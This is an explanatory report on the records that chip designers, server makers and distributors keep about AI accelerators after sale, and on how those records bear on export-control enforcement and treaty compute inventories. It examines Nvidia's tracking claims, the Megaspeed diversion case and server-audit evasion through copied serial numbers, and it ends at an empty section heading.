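# What chip designers, server makers and distributors record about AI chips after sale

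## How an AI chip gets from the factory to a data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and B200 are well-known examples, and AMD, Google and Amazon design others. Data centres install them by the thousand, and the number a company or country can gather in one place strongly affects what AI it can build. An accelerator passes through several firms between the factory and the data centre. Each firm keeps records for its own business, such as invoices and stock lists, and few need to know the chip's whole route. Governments and researchers have recently become interested in these records, first because the United States restricts where accelerators may go, and then because a treaty limiting AI development would need a count of them.

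### From wafer to rack

Nvidia designs accelerators but owns no chip factories. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the outside firms that make its accelerators. A single B200 can be used as an example to show the order of events.

An AI chip begins at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, which prints circuits onto a silicon wafer. Each working piece cut from the wafer is called a logic die. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that this step happens roughly 16 weeks before shipment. Nvidia meanwhile buys high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. This memory comes in stacks that sit beside the logic die and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. According to Epoch AI, a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) then joins the dies and memory stacks on a single base. The result is what most people mean by "the chip".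 Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and pack the final product.

Nvidia owns the chip for most of this time, wherever it is. Nvidia (2026) reported inventories of $25.8 billion at the end of April 2026: $6.6 billion of raw materials, $9.9 billion of work in process and $9.2 billion of finished goods. Nvidia has no factories, so the almost $10 billion of half-made products it owns must be in other companies' buildings. Ownership is less clear at the very start, because Nvidia buys memory and some other parts itself but leaves its suppliers to buy most of the raw materials, so a blank wafer presumably belongs to the foundry.

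Nvidia's ownership ends when control of the product passes to a customer. Nvidia books the revenue at the same time, so this is the first point in the chain where a chip designer has a clear commercial reason to record which customer received which products.

AI chips usually reach the customer already built into a server. Typically, eight AI chips share one board, and a server maker builds that board into a server with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. Larger systems fill a whole rack, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 AI chips. The chip, board, server and rack can each have a separate serial number. Anyone counting chips from sales records has to know which of these an invoice line refers to, because "one unit" may mean one AI chip or 72.

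Ownership passes along the supply chain with the hardware, but not always at the same time. A server maker that buys boards from Nvidia owns them until it sells the finished server. A cloud company that buys directly from Nvidia may own the boards while a hired integrator works on them. Nvidia counts Foxconn and Wistron among its partners for both manufacturing and complete systems, so the same firm can hold some boards as Nvidia's contractor and others as its customer. The data centre building often belongs to a landlord with no claim on the machines inside.

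Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres. A chip that goes from the contract manufacturer into its designer's racks may never be sold to an outside customer, in which case it will not appear in sales records.

### Sales channels

Chips that are sold reach end customers by three main routes, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes for Nvidia. Some end customers buy directly from the designer. Others buy complete servers from a server maker such as Dell, Super Micro, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The rest buy through distributors and resellers.

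Distributors buy in bulk, supply other sellers and seldom deal with the final customer. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major ones, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Resellers are numerous, mostly smaller and spread over the world, and they can sell to one another. A few distributors therefore handle a very large share of the goods, while the names of the final customers are scattered across the records of small companies in many jurisdictions.

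Nvidia divides its customers into direct customers, which buy from it, and indirect customers, which buy through a direct customer. Direct customers include distributors, server makers, cloud companies, AI model makers and system integrators. Indirect customers also include cloud companies and AI model makers, along with enterprises, public bodies and "neoclouds" (newer firms that mainly rent out accelerators). So a cloud company can appear in Nvidia's sales records for some of its chips but not for those it bought from a server maker.

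Nvidia's direct sales are very concentrated. In the year to January 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22% of its $215.9 billion revenue and another for 14%. Nvidia does not name either in its accounts. Either could be a cloud company filling its own data centres or a manufacturer building servers for several clients, and it is hard to work out where the chips are without knowing which.

Avellar and Grunewald think auditors could not trace every chip through paperwork, because too many intermediaries and countries are involved and a foreign reseller's books are hard to get at without its government's help. They propose tracing a random sample instead, mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers. They also warn that sellers can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. Their assessment covers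 what a small export enforcement agency could do within about a year under present law. A treaty with its own powers of access might do better, but it would still have to deal with the same large number of resellers.

### The four parties to a sale

The word "customer" can mean the party that gets the bill, the one that takes delivery, the one that owns the hardware or the one that operates it, and these may be four different parties. Export officials call the operator the end user.

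An AI chip's buyer, owner and operator can each be in a different country, and the chip itself in a fourth, without anything improper in the arrangement. Suppose a server maker sells ten servers, each with eight accelerators, and bills a trading company in the Netherlands. The trading company has already sold the servers on to a leasing company in Ireland. The servers travel by air to a data centre in Thailand. A cloud company in Brazil leases them, runs them remotely and rents out time on them.

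| Role | In the invented sale | Record likely to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Billed | Trading company, Netherlands | The server maker's invoice |
| Receives the goods | Data centre, Thailand | Air waybill; the site's receiving log |
| Owns | Leasing company, Ireland | Lease contract; the lessor's asset register |
| Uses | Cloud company, Brazil | End-user statement, if the seller asked for one |

The 80 accelerators are physically in Thailand, but a clerk working from invoices would place them in the Netherlands, and one working from asset registers would place them in Ireland. The Brazilian company also rents out time on them, and the original sale documents will hardly ever show who its customers are.

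Nvidia reports revenue by where its customers have their headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. On that basis, Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of revenue in the year to January 2026. But Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe, because Taiwanese firms build so many of the world's servers. The Taiwan figure is therefore a poor guide to how many chips are in Taiwan. Nvidia's estimate doesn't show where the chips are either, because it is based on where the end customers are headquartered, and an American cloud company may well put its servers in Finland or Malaysia.

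### What US export controls restrict

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge, says in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it controls these chips because they can serve military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. Broadly, a chip above certain technical thresholds needs a licence before it goes to China or certain other countries. The thresholds concern processing power, processing power relative to chip size, and the speed at which data moves in and out. The first rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. In October 2023 the government added more chips and more countries, and extended the licence requirement to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country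 in the strictest group.

Policy has changed several times since. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration dropped it in May. According to *Trade Compliance Flash*, a bulletin from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, this left sales open to many destinations but tightly controlled for China and the other listed countries. According to *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, in January 2026 BIS began considering licences for China case by case for chips up to roughly the H200, with total sales capped at half the US volume. Nvidia received a licence for small quantities the following month, but had earned nothing from it when it filed its annual report.

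Chips can be cleared for export to a declared destination, with or without a licence, but that clearance doesn't keep them there. A reseller in a permitted country can send servers on to a forbidden one, which officials call diversion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Publicly alleged cases, most of them untested in court, account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends on Epoch AI's guess that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light. Smuggling is probably not the only route, since C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found signs that Chinese universities and research institutes had acquired restricted Nvidia chips directly.

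Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector at a data centre can confirm that the right chips are present only if there is a list of the chips that should be there. Commercial records have therefore become a policy question. The law requires exporters to keep certain papers, but the general rules do not require an inventory log, and Nvidia has maintained that it cannot track its products after sale.

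### What a national compute inventory is for

A national compute inventory records the type, quantity, holder and location of the accelerators in a country. The people who want one mostly have a treaty in mind. Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems, and nearly all the proposals rely on hardware, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count.

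*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains how AI chips could be supervised under an agreement between states. The agreement can set a threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Any set of chips that exceeds the threshold has to be supervised, because its holder could otherwise break the agreement unseen. States declare the chips they already have when they join, and inspectors follow newly made chips from the factory into supervised data centres. Somebody also has to look for existing chips that a state left out of its declaration.

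Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips can feasibly be tracked because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips and dominates packaging, three firms make the memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the leading factories depend on. If the tracking works, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the start.

Tracking would be hardest at the start, because millions of accelerators are already in use and no treaty body monitored them leaving the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of identified sites, which covered only large facilities, accounted for only 15% of the chips. Of the chips without a traced owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China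 and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown holders. Satellites can help with large sites, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten they may fail below about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for some 10,000 H100s. Inspectors would have to rely much more on documents and informants for smaller sites.

The documents that exist for those older chips are largely commercial. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export enforcement could serve as a trial run for treaty verification. That seems right about the methods, but the two jobs differ in scope. An export investigator looks for servers that were diverted unlawfully, while a treaty inspector needs to find all of them, including the great majority that were never diverted and those sold inside the United States, which have no export filing.

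The inspector also cannot rely on a government's own count, because a government that wanted to hide chips would leave them off the list. Auditors usually address this problem through reconciliation, which means comparing two independent records of the same items and accounting for every difference. The sales and shipping records of foreign chip designers and server makers are an obvious candidate for the second record, because the declaring government did not write them.

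## What Nvidia and other chip designers record

A chip designer pays for every chip that a foundry makes to its design, so it is the only firm in the supply chain that can count them all. This makes its records the natural place to check a government's own list against. They contain a lot about the chip and its first buyer, but much less about what happened after that sale.

### Records of the chip

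Records on a chip begin during production, when foundries and packaging firms test the parts and send the results to the designer. The designer needs them to discard bad parts, grade the good ones and find out why a batch failed. Chipmakers commonly burn an identifier into the silicon at this stage, which lets an engineer trace the chip to its production lot, its wafer and often its position on the wafer. The contract manufacturer that later mounts the chip on a board gives the board its own serial number.

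Nvidia's standard management software displays a serial number and a longer unique identifier for each accelerator in a running server, so an inspector can record the numbers for a whole room of machines without opening any of them. But the software runs on a computer the owner controls, and the owner could change it to display any number.

A device key is a partial answer. Nvidia has built one into its main data-centre accelerators since the H100, largely so that customers with confidential work can check that they are running it on genuine hardware. The factory puts a secret number, the private key, into the chip, where nobody is supposed to be able to read it, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. To check the chip later, a remote computer sends it a fresh random number. The chip uses its private key to sign that number and a summary of the firmware it is running,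 then sends the result back. The remote computer checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate. Only the chip that holds the key can produce the right signature, and an old answer can't be reused because the random number changes each time.

A correct signature proves that one particular Nvidia chip replied. It doesn't show where the chip is or who owns it, and the chip can reply only if somebody has connected it to a network and allows the exchange. The signature is still quite useful to an inspector who is already on site. A full list of the certificates would also provide a count of genuine chips, and no customer would have had a chance to edit that count.

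None of these files needs a customer's name, because the engineers who use them care about faults and forgeries.

### Records of the sale

A designer records the customer's name when it sells a chip. The purchase order and invoice list the product, quantity, price and paying company, and the delivery note lists the ship-to address. The designer also has good reason to log which serial numbers went out in each shipment, because it will have to check whether any faulty board that is returned is still under warranty.

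How much these papers reveal depends on the buyer. If a cloud company buys directly and installs the boards in its own data centres, the invoice names the company that will run them, and the ship-to address may be the data centre itself. If a server maker buys them, the invoice names the server maker and the goods go to its factory. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that there are "sources of leakages" on this longer route. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) transcribes part of his testimony.

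When demand exceeds supply, the designer has to decide who gets how many chips. It will want to know whose project a server maker's order is for, partly because a buyer who asks three server makers for quotes can otherwise look like three buyers. The designer's allocation plan can therefore sometimes include the name of a company further down the chain, but it doesn't show who actually received the chips.

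Nvidia also runs a partner programme whose members include server makers and cloud companies. Membership is weak evidence that anyone checked the company carefully. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a new Singapore cloud company, won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Nvidia still listed the server maker Super Micro as a partner. Three months earlier, prosecutors had charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China.

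| Record | What it identifies | Does it name the end user? |
|---|---|---|
| Production and test data | Die, wafer, board | No |
| Chip identifier and device key | One chip | No |
| Order and invoice | Product, quantity, paying customer | Only if the direct customer runs the chips itself |
| Ship-to address | First delivery point | Seldom; it is often a server factory |
| Allocation plan | Intended supply | Sometimes, as a forecast |
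| Partner file | A company | Sometimes, but without listing its chips |

A designer should be able to use these records to confirm that a chip with a given serial number is genuine and to name the company that first bought it. To find out who runs the chip, an inspector would usually also have to ask the server maker.

### Revenue by country

Nvidia's published accounts can be badly misleading about where its chips went, because until the middle of 2025 they broke down revenue by billing address. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* lists $23.7 billion for Singapore in the year to January 2025. That was 18% of Nvidia's reported total of $130.5 billion, second only to the United States. But Nvidia said shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue, because customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing and the goods almost always went elsewhere.

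Nvidia therefore billed at least nine dollars in Singapore for every dollar of hardware that went there. The gap made people wonder whether Singapore was being used to divert chips to China. But a multinational can have ordinary reasons to pay its bills from Singapore, and the billing figure doesn't show whether a buyer had such reasons or was hiding a diversion. To get further, an investigator would need the ship-to addresses and then the server makers' own delivery records.

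Singapore's share of billing grew until it dropped out of the accounts. Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography* (2026) shows Singapore revenue rising from $23.7 billion in January 2025 to $33.2 billion in July, in what appear to be rolling twelve-month figures. The Singapore column is blank from October 2025. Nvidia changed its method that quarter and now sorts revenue by the headquarters of its direct customers, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The magazine says the old method sorted revenue by shipping destination. That can't be right, because Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue under the old method, while goods shipped there made up less than 2%.

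On the new basis, the United States accounted for $149.6 billion of revenue in the year to January 2026, or 69%. Its share the year before, by billing address, was 47%. Some of the increase may come from the change of definition, so the two figures are not enough to conclude that American data centres took a much larger part of Nvidia's output.

The new method shows more clearly which companies Nvidia depends on, but it is no better for locating chips. If a Californian server maker's boards end up in Malaysia, Nvidia now counts the sale as American. Under the old method, it would have counted the sale wherever it billed the server maker.

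The same caution applies to the $19.7 billion in revenue that Stock Analysis lists for China in the year to January 2026. That figure includes Chinese companies' direct purchases even if the hardware never enters China, but omits hardware smuggled in through a Taiwanese server maker.

### Nvidia's statements on tracking and diversion

By early May 2025 Nvidia had publicly claimed that it could not track its products after sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Bill Foster, the Democratic congressman behind the bill and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

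The method has the chip exchange messages with a secure server, which times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this would show roughly which country a chip was in. BIS knew far less at the time. Fist said the agency had no idea which exported chips to investigate first.

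The claim "cannot track" therefore reflected what Nvidia had chosen to build and switch on. Nvidia has since deployed Fleet Intelligence, software meant to help detect smuggling.

Later in May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and he denied it again in November, according to Warren's letter. The denials are hard to reconcile with the claim about tracking, because if Nvidia couldn't tell where its chips went, it would have had little evidence either way. By its own account, Nvidia had also stopped selling by November to Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department had been investigating for possible export violations.

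In June 2026 he argued instead that building data centres from smuggled products was a dead end, because Nvidia would not support or repair them (The Next Web, 2026). That claim is about how useful smuggled chips are, and it could be true even if smuggling is happening.

On 1 December 2026, House committees questioned Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors for 11 hours. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, who said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Two days later, Huang publicly told a Senate committee that, to his regret, he now thought people were smuggling machines that contain Nvidia's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

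Huang did not concede that Megaspeed was responsible, but his wording changed slightly between his House and Senate statements. His prepared statement for the House session said that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". The Senate version, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), said "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and mentioned recent reports that raise further questions. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

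That defence rests on belief, which matters because several export obligations depend on what a seller knows about the user and the destination, according to BIS guidance quoted in Warren's letter. Under the guidance, a seller who goes ahead despite unexplained warning signs risks the same treatment as one who knew. This is meant to discourage sellers from trying to protect themselves by not asking.

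### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is the best available test of these records, because investigators, journalists and Nvidia have all tried to count its chips. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, founded the company in Singapore in 2023. Bloomberg calls it a neocloud and says it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts its reported purchases of Nvidia hardware since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 accelerators.

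Some of Megaspeed's largest recorded deals were with a Chinese group that wanted computing power. That was not in itself unlawful. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), earlier US rules did not fully cover Chinese firms that used chips in overseas data centres. A Chinese engineer could quite possibly log in to a server in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules, but moving that server to Shanghai without a licence would break them.

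The most reliable part of the timeline comes from the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers, carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in what the statement calls a criminal investigation.

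*The New York Times* has published a different account, citing unnamed officials. It reported that Commerce stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). Commerce insists that it acted "strictly by the book", as quoted in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

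Nvidia has given more than one reason for cutting Megaspeed off. In the summer of 2026 its general counsel told a White House official that the cause was bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). When House members asked Jensen Huang for the reason, he could not recall or did not know, according to the committee majority's summary. At the Senate hearing he attributed the decision to inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, where "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes", as quoted in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). A server maker that hears only about bad publicity has much less reason to stop shipping than one that hears Megaspeed did not want some boxes inspected.

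Megaspeed still got new chips during the ban. Malaysian trade records found by Bloomberg show that it imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the ban began. Stanciuc puts their value at about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. Nvidia says that the ban still stands, and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components.

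Both things could be true if the chips came from a server maker that Nvidia had already supplied. Megaspeed's contract records, which Reuters reviewed, list one possible source, the supplier of an $804 million order for GB300 hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). That supplier has ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023, and appears to be Aivres, a server maker in California. The order and the Malaysian imports differ by only about 2% in value, so they may be the same goods, but settling this would require matching serial numbers. Nvidia now says it is completing its due diligence on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it, so it is unclear where Aivres would have got the chips.

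On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Sellers now need a licence to send them anything subject to US export rules, and officials will refuse licences by default. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any took place.

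Five days later Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. *The New York Times* has separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to her. The reports raise questions about Megaspeed, which Huang founded, but a link to her does not prove that the company shipped the servers.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in breach of US rules. According to Public Trust Tracker, no charges or court filings were public at the start of December 2026.

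### Sale, user and location

When Nvidia says that it cannot track its products, it might mean that it has no record of the sale, that it doesn't know the end user, or that it cannot locate the chip. Different evidence is relevant to each of these claims, but people who argue about Megaspeed tend to treat them as the same.

Nvidia must have a record of any chips it sold directly to Megaspeed, since no company books revenue without an invoice. It must also have had some record of indirect sales, or some way to get one, because it gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. But Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 short, which is more than a third of the roughly 136,000 accelerators that Megaspeed reportedly bought in all.

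The shortfall may have arisen because Nvidia relied on partners who reported late or incompletely, or because some servers passed through a reseller that no partner mentioned. Some sales may also have been recorded under another name. The blacklisting rule lists "7Road International" as an alias for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, and a search of sales records for "Megaspeed" would miss anything under that alias. Less innocent explanations are also possible. Megaspeed was a very large customer and the US government was asking about it, so Nvidia's figures are unlikely to be better for a small customer in a country that nobody is investigating.

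Nvidia has a stronger case when it says it doesn't know the end user. It knew Megaspeed well enough to make it a partner, but Megaspeed rented its machines out to other users. Reuters found that even Megaspeed's internal records, which cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, don't show who ultimately ran work on its machines, or whether any of those users were Chinese companies logging in from elsewhere. Apex appears repeatedly as a customer, but it may have been buying for other parts of Alibaba or for somebody else.

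The contract records also don't reliably show how much hardware Megaspeed had. They add up to $13.3 billion, nearly three times its reported hardware purchases, because the total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals. It also includes about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Reuters could not establish which deals went through.

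The units are also uncertain. One Apex entry records $2.12 billion for 615 "systems" and another records $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million a system in both cases. The Malaysian import figures imply a price of $45,000 a chip, at which 72 chips would cost about $3.2 million. A system is therefore probably a 72-chip rack, in which case the two entries would cover about 76,000 chips, compared with 1,055 if each system were a single chip.

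Nvidia tried to locate the chips by sending people to look, which any seller can do if the customer agrees. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. The following month it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, without giving a number. Nvidia told the US government it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment. Warren told the Senate hearing that Jensen Huang had once claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips.

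An inspection can miss chips that aren't on the inspectors' list. If Nvidia's staff used the same count that Nvidia gave to officials, they could have found every chip on the list and still missed 50,000. An inspection's findings also go out of date quickly. Megaspeed imported those 17,544 GB300s in the same month that Nvidia declared everything accounted for.

Nvidia had incomplete sales records and usually no record of the final user. It could locate chips through site visits, to the extent that the customer allowed them. A good part of the difficulty was missing paperwork, although the general statement that Nvidia cannot track its products suggests a single technical obstacle.

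### AMD and Google

AMD's position should be much like Nvidia's. It also sells accelerators to server makers and cloud companies, so its invoices will often trace chips only as far as a server factory. The Megaspeed case involved Nvidia hardware, however, so it doesn't show whether AMD would have produced a better count.

Google's case is different because it has kept most of the chips it designs in its own data centres. Two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its network, for security purposes. Google did not comment. The claim is plausible because Google owns the machines and runs their software, so it doesn't need a customer's permission to locate a chip. It will also have an account name for anyone who rents time on the chip, although that customer may be acting for somebody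 else.

Google's records would be the most complete for a treaty inspector but also the hardest to check, because there is no buyer whose records the inspector could compare with them. The inspector would have to compare Google's inventory with the records of the foundry and contract manufacturers that made the chips.

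## What server makers record and how they audit their customers

Most of the accelerators that Nvidia sells go into servers that another company builds. That company usually knows which accelerators are in each server and who bought it, so its records show where the accelerators went after Nvidia sold them. Server makers sometimes visit customers after delivery to check that the machines are still there. US prosecutors have described in some detail how people linked to Super Micro, a large Californian server maker, allegedly got around those visits.

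### The file on one server

The file begins with an order, which specifies the model and number of accelerators, the ordinary processors, the memory and the network cards. The factory gives the server a serial number and prints it on a label for the case. It normally also stores the number in a small memory chip on the main board, where software can read it. Workers scan the barcodes of the main parts as they assemble the machine, which creates a parts list for that server. Before shipping, the factory usually runs the server under heavy load, and the test software can read the accelerators' serial numbers directly from the hardware, which should reveal mistakes in the parts list.

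Server makers keep parts lists to handle routine hardware faults. If a batch of power supplies is faulty, the maker needs to know which customers have them. If a customer returns a dead accelerator, the maker needs to know whether it came from one of its machines.

The rest of the file is commercial and includes the customer's name, the invoice, the delivery address and any support contract. For restricted hardware it should also have an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the server, where and for what.

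One of the ten servers in the earlier invented sale, which a Dutch trading company bought and a Brazilian cloud company runs in Thailand, might have a file like this:

| Entry | Invented content | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Server serial number | SV-2041 | Factory |
| Accelerators | AC-5501 to AC-5508, on board BD-731 | Factory scanners and test software |
| Customer | Trading company, Netherlands | Sales department, from the order |
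| Delivery address | Data centre, Thailand | Buyer; the carrier had to find it |
| End user | Cloud company, Brazil | Buyer's statement |
| Support contract | Brazilian company, Thai site | Whoever registered the server |

Some entries are more reliable than others. The factory has no motive to falsify the parts list, and the delivery address has to exist for the carrier to deliver there. But the end-user entry relies on what the buyer said, unless the server maker has checked it.

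Unlike a smuggler, an honest customer has a reason to keep the address in the support entry up to date, because otherwise the engineer will go to the wrong building. Nvidia told CRN that it refuses to support diverted systems, so the support file on a smuggled server will probably stay empty. A customer with thousands of servers and no reported faults might therefore deserve a closer look, although some large operators do their own repairs.

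### From a chip to a buyer

Suppose investigators find accelerator AC-5503 in a country where it should not be. Nvidia can look up the number and confirm that it sold the chip, on board BD-731, to the server maker. The server maker searches its parts lists and finds that the board went into server SV-2041. Its sales file lists the Dutch trading company as the buyer. To trace the chip further, the investigators need the trading company's records.

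The server maker can also search the same records in the other direction, starting from the Dutch company's order, to list all ten servers and all 80 accelerators. An auditor would want to take this list to Thailand.

Repairs can break the recorded link between a chip and its server. If AC-5503 fails, a technician replaces it with AC-9120, and nobody updates the parts list, an auditor will find one accelerator missing and another that isn't on the list. AC-5503 may go to a different customer after repair, while the file still places it in Thailand. Such errors are innocent, but someone who removed accelerators on purpose could use them as an excuse.

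An owner can also move the whole board of eight accelerators to another case. The original case would still have its genuine label and be at the declared address, so an auditor who checked only case labels would count eight accelerators that were no longer there.

Some accelerators, including one version of the H100, come as cards that fit into ordinary servers. A reseller may buy the servers and cards separately and install the cards itself. In that case the server maker has no accelerator numbers to search.

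After a resale, the server maker's file on SV-2041 still lists the correct eight accelerators but the wrong owner. The server maker may learn of the sale only if the new owner asks for support.

### What triggers an audit and what it covers

A server maker has no general right to enter a customer's data centre. It can write a right of inspection into the sales contract, but its main leverage is the customer's need for further shipments. A customer that wants more servers will usually allow an inspection, but one that has bought everything it needs may be slow to respond.

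Server makers audit some customers at the request of a chip designer. In late 2024 the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia to find out how its chips were reaching China, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. Nvidia then asked Super Micro and Dell to check customers in Southeast Asia. The checks were meant to verify that these customers still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune (2025), which reported this while Singapore was investigating possible fraud in server shipments.

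A server maker can also act on its own suspicions. One reason for suspicion is fast growth in a customer's orders, which prosecutors say led Super Micro's compliance staff to hold shipments to one buyer. Another is a customer ordering more machines than its buildings can power, which is easy to check roughly. A buyer of 50,000 H100s should be able to name data centres with at least 50 megawatts between them, and the same number of newer accelerators would need more.

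Avellar and Grunewald describe how a thorough site inspection would work. The customer first sends the export licence, the end-use statement, shipping and receiving logs, a map of the racks and an inventory with serial numbers. It also names the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors compare the number of chips and their serial numbers with the inventory, checking a random sample by hand.

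The inventory should come from the server maker's parts lists, because a customer that has sold 200 servers could leave them off its own inventory.

Some auditors work remotely from photographs or live video, which is much cheaper than visiting. Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective and remote video as moderately effective, because it is easier to stage a scene for a camera or generate the footage with AI.

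Customers can deceive auditors even during a site visit by bringing in servers from another site beforehand. Auditors can limit this by visiting several sites at the same time.

Servers in a data centre are plugged in, so an auditor can ask the operator to run something on them, but servers in a warehouse may be sealed in boxes with no suitable power supply nearby. A buyer may have a good reason to store new servers while builders finish a data centre, but accelerators lose value quickly and earn nothing in storage. An auditor who finds thousands of them in a warehouse should at least ask when the data centre will open, and then visit it.

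### Duplicated serial numbers

*The Information* reported in December 2024 that smugglers were evading these checks. Some customers had copied the serial numbers of servers they bought from Super Micro and attached them to other servers, according to a Reuters summary carried by ThePrint. An auditor would then find the right number of machines with the right serial numbers, even though the original servers were somewhere else. TweakTown attributes the claim to a person close to Super Micro, and adds that some smugglers also changed the serial number in the server's operating system, so a software check would return the false number too.

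Five people involved in smuggling told *The Information* that they had so far got through Super Micro's recent inspections. Their word is weak evidence on its own, because they were boasting about a crime to a reporter, and smugglers whom the inspectors had caught were less likely to be available for interview. The report also doesn't show how often the method worked. But the method is cheap and needs little skill, and later criminal charges describe something very similar.

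Nvidia replied that it insists on strict compliance and that grey-market resales burden its business. Super Micro said it follows all US export requirements. In their replies, neither company said whether the inspections worked.

A server maker could catch some copies by comparing serial numbers across its customers, since the same number should never appear in two places. This works only if the maker sees both machines. If the genuine server is in China and its owner never asks for support, the maker will see only the copy.

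By the end of 2024, then, Super Micro had public warning that labels on servers were not good evidence.

### The Super Micro indictment

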